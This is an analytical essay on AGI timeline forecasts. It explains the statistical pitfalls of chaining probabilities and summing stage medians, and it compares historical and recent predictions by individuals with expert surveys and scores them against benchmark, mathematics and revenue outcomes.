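Even if each probability is correctly conditioned on the earlier steps, multiplying them gives too low an answer when some steps aren't necessary. Suppose AGI will be affordable once software and hardware together become a million times more efficient, and each has a 50% chance of improving at least a thousandfold by 2043. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 25%. But a ten-thousandfold gain in software and a hundredfold gain in hardware would also reach a million. If each is as likely to exceed a thousandfold by some factor as to fall short by the same factor, the chance of reaching a million is 50%.

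Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine software and hardware within their cost step. They then multiply the probability of that step by those of separate steps for algorithms, learning speed and the supply of chips, which can partly make up for one another, as software and hardware can. For example, an AGI that needed less computation would also need fewer chips.

Their list includes five kinds of events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments or an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries. If such an event had a 3% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline, the overall chance would be 0.996 × 0.03 + 0.004, or 3.4%. That is still low, but it is more than eight times the original 0.4%, even though most people would call a 3% event very unlikely.

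AI's help with AI research matters most here, because it could make several steps easier at once. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is therefore stronger evidence against the 0.4% estimate than success at any single step would be. The finding doesn't show that robots or power stations will arrive any sooner.

The opposite mistake is to treat alternative routes to AGI as independent when they aren't. Someone who wants AGI to look likely can list ten routes, give each a 10% chance and report a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one will work. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, the true figure could be as low as 10%.

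### Adding the lengths of stages

Forecasts that add the lengths of successive stages go wrong for a different reason. Suppose three stages remain before AGI, each starting when the previous one ends. Their lengths are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, so a stage that is still under way has the same chance of ending in the next month however long it has already lasted.

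Each stage has a median length of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years. The three medians add up to 4.2 years, but the median of the total is 5.3 years. Counting from January 2027, the date given by adding the medians is February 2031, when there is only a 34% chance that all three stages are finished. The chance reaches 50% in May 2032.

The stages' medians don't add up to the median of the total because the possible lengths are skewed. A stage can't be more than 1.4 years shorter than its median, but it can be five years longer, and with three stages there is a good chance that at least one will run much longer than its median. The means do add up, so the mean total here is six years. The gap between the summed medians and the true median grows with the number of stages. For ten stages, the medians add up to 13.9 years, while the median total is 19.3 years.

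The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by simulating whole paths and taking the median of their finishing dates. The problem doesn't arise for a capability scale, which orders levels without estimating how long each will take.

The same three stages also show why multiplying can be too pessimistic. Suppose the deadline is six years away and a forecaster allows two years for each stage. Each has a 63% chance of finishing within its two years, so the chance that all three do is 0.63³, or 25%. But if one stage overruns, another can finish early enough to make up the time, so the chance of completing all three within six years is 58%.

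### Delays with a common cause

The stages of AI development are unlikely to be independent. A shortage of chips would slow all of them, and so would a law limiting large training runs. When delays go together, a long stage no longer tends to be offset by a short one, so the total is less certain. For three stages that each have a variance of 4, and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the variance of the total is

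3 × 4 + 6 × 4*ρ* = 12 + 24*ρ*

The standard deviation is the square root of this. It rises from 3.5 years when the stages are independent to 4.9 when *ρ* is 0.5 and 6 when *ρ* is 1.

| Relationship between stages | Median total | 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.3 years | 2.2 to 10.6 years |
| All three always the same length | 4.2 years | 0.6 to 13.8 years |

In the extreme case in the second row, adding the medians gives the right median, but the range is much wider and the chance of AGI within a year rises from about 1% to 15%. A forecaster who assumes independence can therefore give a reasonable central date but badly underestimate the chances of a very early or very late arrival.

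### Checking a chain

A reader can test any chain of steps without being an expert on AI.

1. Imagine that AGI has arrived and one of the steps never happened. If that is easy to picture, the step isn't required. Robots belong in a chain that leads to AI doing nearly all work, but not in one about cognitive work alone. Removing them from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list raises 0.4% to 0.7%.
2. Describe the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded, including why they did, and estimate the next step again. If the later figures don't rise, there should be a reason, such as a deadline that is getting close.
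3. Merge several steps into one question. The first five steps above amount to a 1.1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 even if nothing interrupts development. A reader who accepts each of the five figures but finds 1.1% absurd has to change at least one of them.
4. Look for events that could speed things up as well as events that could slow them down.
5. If the chain adds lengths, find out whether they are means, medians or most likely values. Only means can be added safely, and the result is a mean, which may be well after the median.
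6. Ask whether each stage really has to wait for the one before. If the three two-year stages could all start at once, the median time to finish them would be 3.2 years instead of 5.3.

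## Dated predictions by individuals beside survey medians

Most of the AGI dates people quote come without a list of steps or a published calculation. A scientist or chief executive names a year, often in an interview, and seldom gives a probability. The table compares each of the best-known predictions with the survey or panel median closest in time.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date | Stated chance | Survey or panel median |
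|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | None | 1992–2022 (asked in 1972) |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | By 1980 | None | 1992–2022 (asked in 1972) |
| Minsky | 1967 | Creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | None | 1992–2022 (asked in 1972) |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 | None | No survey |
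| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside this range | No survey |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025–2028 | 90% for 2018–2036 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil | By 2012 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | None | 2040 |
| Marcus | 2022 | No AGI | Through 2029 | Offered a bet | 2060 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025–2026 | "Probably" | 2047 |
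| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2027–2028 | None | 2047 |
| Altman | By April 2025 | AGI | By 2030 | None | 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | Superhuman AI | 2027 | Most likely year | 2047 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | None | 2050 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% | 2050 |

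Nearly everyone who expected AGI by a particular year gave an earlier date than the survey median, where there is one to compare. The gap was 11 to 15 years for Legg in 2009 and Kurzweil, and is about 20 years for most of the company leaders. The wider gap doesn't show that individuals have become more extreme, because the two medians aren't directly comparable. The 2009 median of 2040 came from people at an AGI conference, whom AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes as probably "highly selected for being optimistic". The 2047 median is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which includes physical work.

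### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1960 essay that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) gives 1985 as the deadline, probably because a 1965 book reprinted the essay.

Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts while working for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. Simon was writing about what machines could do technically, and he was wrong about that, but he wasn't predicting mass unemployment by 1980. He expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face.

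The mathematician I. J. Good described his uncertainty more carefully than most forecasters do now. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years. Like LEAP's date, this guess was conditional on somebody building the machine within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than anyone at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eleven years his central date had slipped by fifteen, from 1979 to 1994, though the new target was also harder.

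The most quoted early forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who may never have made it. Darrach (1970), in the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up".

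Darrach is not a reliable witness. He misspelled the name of the robot Shakey and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot, said his team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Minsky's memory may not be reliable either. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981.

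Minsky's own 1967 statement, that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, is safer to use than the prediction of three to eight years in Darrach's article. Other researchers in that article thought three to eight years was wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. Later writers have mostly repeated the shorter estimate and left out the reply.

The British and American computer scientists whom Michie surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. In the version of the results Muehlhauser uses, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. Müller and Bostrom's percentages for the same survey add up to only 62, but they may be numbers of people. If so, 18 of 62 people, or 29%, chose 20 years or less, close to Muehlhauser's 27%. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between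 Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also finds Michie's respondents more pessimistic than the six earliest public forecasts in its data.

### From Moravec to Legg

Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005, so there is no survey median to compare with the forecasts of the late 1980s and 1990s. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

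The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, praise this wording for being easy to check, but the result still depends on how the test is run. The organisers of the 2009 survey told participants to assume an hour-long conversation instead of a five-minute one, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks.

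The blogger Al Fin (2009) reports in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg also predicted that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be common by 2020.

At the end of 2011 Legg said his forecast was unchanged and described it as a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. That curve has a median of around 2027 and reaches 90% in about 2036 or 2037. Around the same time, an interviewer asked him for three dates, and he gave 2018 for a 10% chance, 2028 for 50% and 2050 for 90%. His median was nearly the same in both formats, but his 90% date was more than a decade later in the interview.

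### Company leaders and sceptics

Legg's date has stayed near 2028 ever since, but it now refers more specifically to "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines this as an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as devising scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that he raised his estimate from 50% to a provisional 65% in November 2026.

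Legg's predicted date has not changed since 2009 if by "human-level AI" he originally meant minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI, the date has moved later, to the early 2030s.

Demis Hassabis, Legg's fellow co-founder, uses the more demanding definition of AGI, which requires every human cognitive ability. He suggests testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that during 2026 he shortened his forecast from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. He therefore expects in 2028 or 2029 roughly what Legg's figures put in 2030 or later, even though their headline dates look almost the same.

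Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. The table's entry for Sam Altman of OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote in April 2025 that he, Hassabis and Amodei had all predicted AGI within five years. Elon Musk said in an April 2024 interview that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, and that period has since passed.

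Sceptics are harder to put in a table because they tend to say when AGI won't arrive. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by the end of 2029. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could offer the same bet as someone who thinks it is impossible. Marcus's other statements are often about narrower claims. Todd notes that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Marcus's remark was badly wrong, but it was about mathematics, and the bet is still open.

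Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as arguing publicly that AGI is several decades away.

### A forecast with no definition

Some predictions are too vague to compare with anything. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI and offers only the speed of AI progress as an explanation. In a year's time, readers could disagree about whether AGI had arrived, and neither side could prove the other wrong.

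The report's forecasts are usually easier to check. An earlier one was that AI agents would handle more than 5% of large retailers' online sales. The 5% threshold made it possible to mark the forecast as a miss, even though agents did start shopping.

Lee offers two defences of "AGI 2027". The first is that the prediction may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious forecast. The second is that the date depends largely on which definition of AGI is chosen. That is true, but it is a reason to state the definition, because the prediction can't be scored without one.

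### Ninety-five predictions

A few famous people may not be typical of those who predict AGI in public. Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, using these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the middle.
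- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source summarised several experts' opinions, he took the middle expert's.
- If the only date was for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used it unchanged.

Armstrong had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive within a century could be dated to 2050, the middle of the range, or to 2100, the deadline.

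The results didn't suggest much skill. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI will arrive, and that people tend to expect it in 15 to 25 years no matter when they are asked.

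Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do poorly. People get better at judgements they make repeatedly when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but AI forecasters may wait decades to find out. Armstrong and Sotala also thought steady work, such as making faster chips, was easier to predict than new ideas, and many forecasters assumed without argument that AGI needed only steady work.

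Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency for forecasters to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these were within five years of the expected date of death.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence than the rest. By 2012, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed only if it gave a date within 42 years. Forecasts for a century ahead couldn't have failed yet, so the failed predictions were bound to be shorter-range ones.

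### The error and what survived it

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument, and exactly 62 predictions had that label. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was the mistake.

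An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates calculated from a cleaned-up version of the data.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
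|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong's new analysis shows that predictions do differ between groups. AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, and people outside all three fields (the "others") gave the latest dates. The original reason for thinking experts no different was therefore wrong, but this doesn't show that they are more accurate. Every group except the "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away.

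AI Impacts reduced the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, but the cleaned data still have problems. Some of the groups are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. There were also far fewer independent opinions than predictions. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts in a graph of this collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

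AI Impacts counted a statement such as "we will have AI by 2060" as a prediction of 2060, even if the speaker would have named 2030 as the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. This makes some public predictions look later than the forecasters' medians.

Even so, when AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, it estimated that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. The difference was 11 years for AI researchers in one set of interviews. But about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference, and in one the survey date was two years earlier. Today's 20-year gap between company leaders and surveys is therefore larger than one would expect from the old data.

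### Why individuals give earlier dates

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts define the milestone differently. A computer could pass a Turing test and still be unable to do every job, and minimal AGI only has to do the tasks that most people can do. Comparing a prediction for either with a survey median for HLMI therefore makes the individual look more optimistic than comparing forecasts of the same event would.

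Company leaders also know things that survey respondents don't. 80,000 Hours says they have the best view of the next generation of AI and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected in six months have taken six to eighteen. Seeing unreleased models should help a lot with forecasts for next year, but less with choosing between 2029 and 2050, unless those models show that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

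Leaders who are raising money have a reason to say that AGI is close. But Legg was predicting 2028 before DeepMind existed, so he can't have chosen that date to serve the company. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to found AI companies, so company leaders would predict earlier dates than other researchers even if all of them were sincere. Not all founders expect AGI soon, however, as Erdil's long timelines show.

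Further selection happens when people decide whether to speak and others decide whom to quote. Suppose that 20% of researchers expect AGI within ten years, 30% in ten to 25 years, and 50% later. If the first group is five times as likely as the last to announce their forecasts, and the middle group is twice as likely, then 48% of the announcements will be for AGI within ten years. Even if nobody exaggerates, the median announced forecast will be a little over ten years, compared with 25 years among all researchers.

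FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked forecasters who had published at least two precise dates, and found that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or update the ones they make. Every tracked forecaster who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, though many had moved later during 2025. These forecasters respond to the same news and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

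The last cause is confusion between the most likely year and the median. Legg's 2011 curve had a mode of 2025, a median of 2027 and a mean of 2028, and a journalist could have put any of them in a headline. *AI 2027* caused the same confusion on a larger scale, since its authors' medians were later than 2027. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's median for AGI was about 2031 around when it was published.

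After publishing new forecasts, the group wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct "substantial errors" in several news articles about them. A reader who mistook 2027 for Lifland's median and then heard that he expected AGI in the early 2030s would think he had pushed his forecast back several years, but much of the difference was there originally because his median was already later than 2027.

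### From 2027 to 2050

The same causes help explain the largest gap in 2026, between the AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 and LEAP's median of 2050 for AGI. The table starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast and changes one thing at a time. The size of each change is a rough guess, but together they give some idea of how much of the 23-year gap comes from disagreement about facts.

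| Difference | Effect on the date | Disagreement about facts? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI instead of a SAR | Up to a year later | No, if one accepts the project's view of what follows a SAR |
| AGI must be on sale and affordable | One or two years later | Mostly not |
| Somebody may slow development | About three years later | Partly |
| LEAP answered in spring, not November | One to three years later | No, the forecasters had different information |
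| Doubts about AI speeding up its own progress and spreading to other work | The remaining 14 to 18 years | Yes |

The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, will arrive before 2028, so it expects little delay between a SAR and TED-AI. LEAP's definition of AGI requires less skill than TED-AI, so AGI by that definition should arrive slightly earlier.

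A company could build such an AI and keep it for its own research, or the AI could need so many chips to run that few customers could afford it. LEAP's cost condition is fairly loose, since it allows up to five times the cost of human labour. A delay of more than a couple of years between building the AI and selling it within that limit would require either very expensive AI or a company with strong reasons not to sell it.

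The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI much, while LEAP's question has no such condition. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2031 if nobody intervenes, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out AGI over that period. The overall chance then reaches 50% when the no-slowdown figure reaches 71% (0.5/0.7), in the first half of 2031. How likely governments and companies are to slow AI down is a factual question, but more about politics than technology.

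The Metaculus median date for general AI moved earlier by more than two years between February and mid-2026, and LEAP's experts answered before METR's November study of Anthropic. Many of these experts would probably give an earlier date now, but a shift of ten years seems unlikely because the panel's opinions about AI's importance had changed only slowly before.

LEAP's assumption that AGI arrives this century narrows the gap by making the experts' median earlier. Without it, the median would be around 2057 and the gap about thirty years.

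The rest of the gap is mostly disagreement about how AI will develop, since the two forecasts still differ widely on similar events. Two claims are in dispute. The first is that AI's help with AI research will keep growing fast enough to outweigh the shortage of chips and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The second is that an AI that excels at research will soon be good at other cognitive work, such as running a law firm's caseload. LEAP's experts could accept the first claim and expect a SAR by 2030, but still give 2050 for AGI because they reject the second. In that case, the choice of milestone would account for most of the gap, rather than the year or less attributed to it in the table.

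We don't know how many panelists think this way, because the panel hasn't given a date for a SAR. Ordinary benchmark results may not resolve the disagreement either. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later, so their disagreement must be largely about what that progress leads to. Asking LEAP's experts when they expect a SAR, and how long after it they expect AGI, would show which of the two claims they and the AI Futures Project disagree on.

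## How the forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can yet score LEAP's forecast of 2050 or the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027. A few other forecast dates have passed without AGI, unless one accepts Greg Brockman's personal view that OpenAI has reached it. Until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be scored, so they will all be misses, however good the forecasters were.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a list of this kind. It includes the three-to-eight-year forecast that Marvin Minsky denied making. It also counts I. J. Good as wrong for writing in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. If Good meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, which is poor but much better than the 1 he would have scored had he been certain.

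The most informative forecast in the archive is about chess. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Because the event has happened, we know how wrong they were. Most of the evidence about today's forecasters also comes from milestones short of AGI, such as test scores, task lengths, revenue and mathematical problems.

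### AI researchers

The largest error so far is about mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was for AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, 21 months after the survey. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

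The researchers' median was 2054, so a solution in 2026 should have been a considerable surprise. The size of the error depends on how much probability they gave to an early solution. If the chance was the same every year, a median 29 years away implies a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. If the chance started low and rose, as in the gamma curve used earlier for three imaginary researchers, the chance within 21 months was about 0.5%.

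Some of LEAP's experts were much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of them gave about 81% or more to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave about 30% or less. The Brier score is 0.04 for an 81% forecast and 0.49 for a 30% one. This disagreement is lost in an average, and it would be useful to know whether the experts in the top quarter also expect AGI sooner.

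Researchers did better on an earlier set of milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, who expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, school essays by 2026 and truck driving by 2027. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review of the survey's 32 milestones, judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right". ChatGPT met the essay milestone in 2022, about four years early, but AI still hadn't mastered folding laundry or the video game Angry Birds.

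That verdict is about an average, which can be right even if the forecasts were too late for writing and too early for laundry. The next two dated milestones on the list, truck driving in 2027 and retail work in 2031, both involve the physical world. HLMI includes physical work, so these milestones will test forecasts of it better than another result in mathematics would.

### The 2022 tournament

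In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

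| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the experts a joint probability about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones.

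Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the experts' worse forecasts on climate technology offset their better ones on AI. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts seem to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI but not for hydrogen. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight.

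The tournament also supports simple trend extrapolation, at least over a couple of years. Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

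An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar split in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered cash prizes. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panelists began forecasting in mid-2025, and AI has already passed several of the levels they expected for the end of 2026. Todd joined the panel that August and has published his answers. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panelists expected lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

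Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI scored 53% a year before that date. Panelists' forecasts of AI use were closer. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value midway between the old and new trends. He also added percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

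Similar caution would explain LEAP's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon. The panel answered in spring 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

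The median expert's forecast implies

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings

in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That was METR's original long-run trend, and progress had been faster since 2024. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to the 6 hours that Todd forecast.

The experts' longer-range forecast was slower still. Their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Together with their median forecast for the end of 2026, this implies that the horizon would then take well over two years to double, though the two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert believed this. The median superforecaster said 2028. In November METR reported models that could do about a working week of human work. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons implies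 an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, about what the median expert expected in 2030.

Revenue also exceeded the forecast of LEAP's superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Later reports lowered OpenAI's figure, which Fortune put at about $50 billion at the end of November. But the superforecasters' number was still too low, because Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion by September. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for all the frontier companies, was too high.

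### A more optimistic group

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the 421 people who took the AI Digest's survey on 2025 with what happened. Most of the respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
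| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents did well on benchmarks. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was within a point of the actual score, while most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected AI to score lower than that even at the end of 2026. But anyone can join a survey like this, and people who expected little from AI probably didn't take part, so the group would have looked worse in a year of slow progress.

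Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure from August 2024. Many multiplied it by two or three, but revenue grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the true year-end figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

They also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much.

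Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters. On Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. She points out that the usual complaint is the opposite, that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate usefulness.

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast can also be partly graded, because its inputs were yearly growth rates. In a retrospective quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that Cotra was fairly close on spending and the price of computing. But algorithmic efficiency rose about 200% a year, not the forecast 30%, which over five years compounds to a 243-fold gain rather than a fourfold one. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of progress on an old image-recognition task, where improvements were smaller than at the frontier.

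### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numbers in *AI 2027* partly so that people could check them. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 100% means that a measure is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion that June, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. The rise took six months instead of two, so its pace was about 33%.

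| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among American companies |

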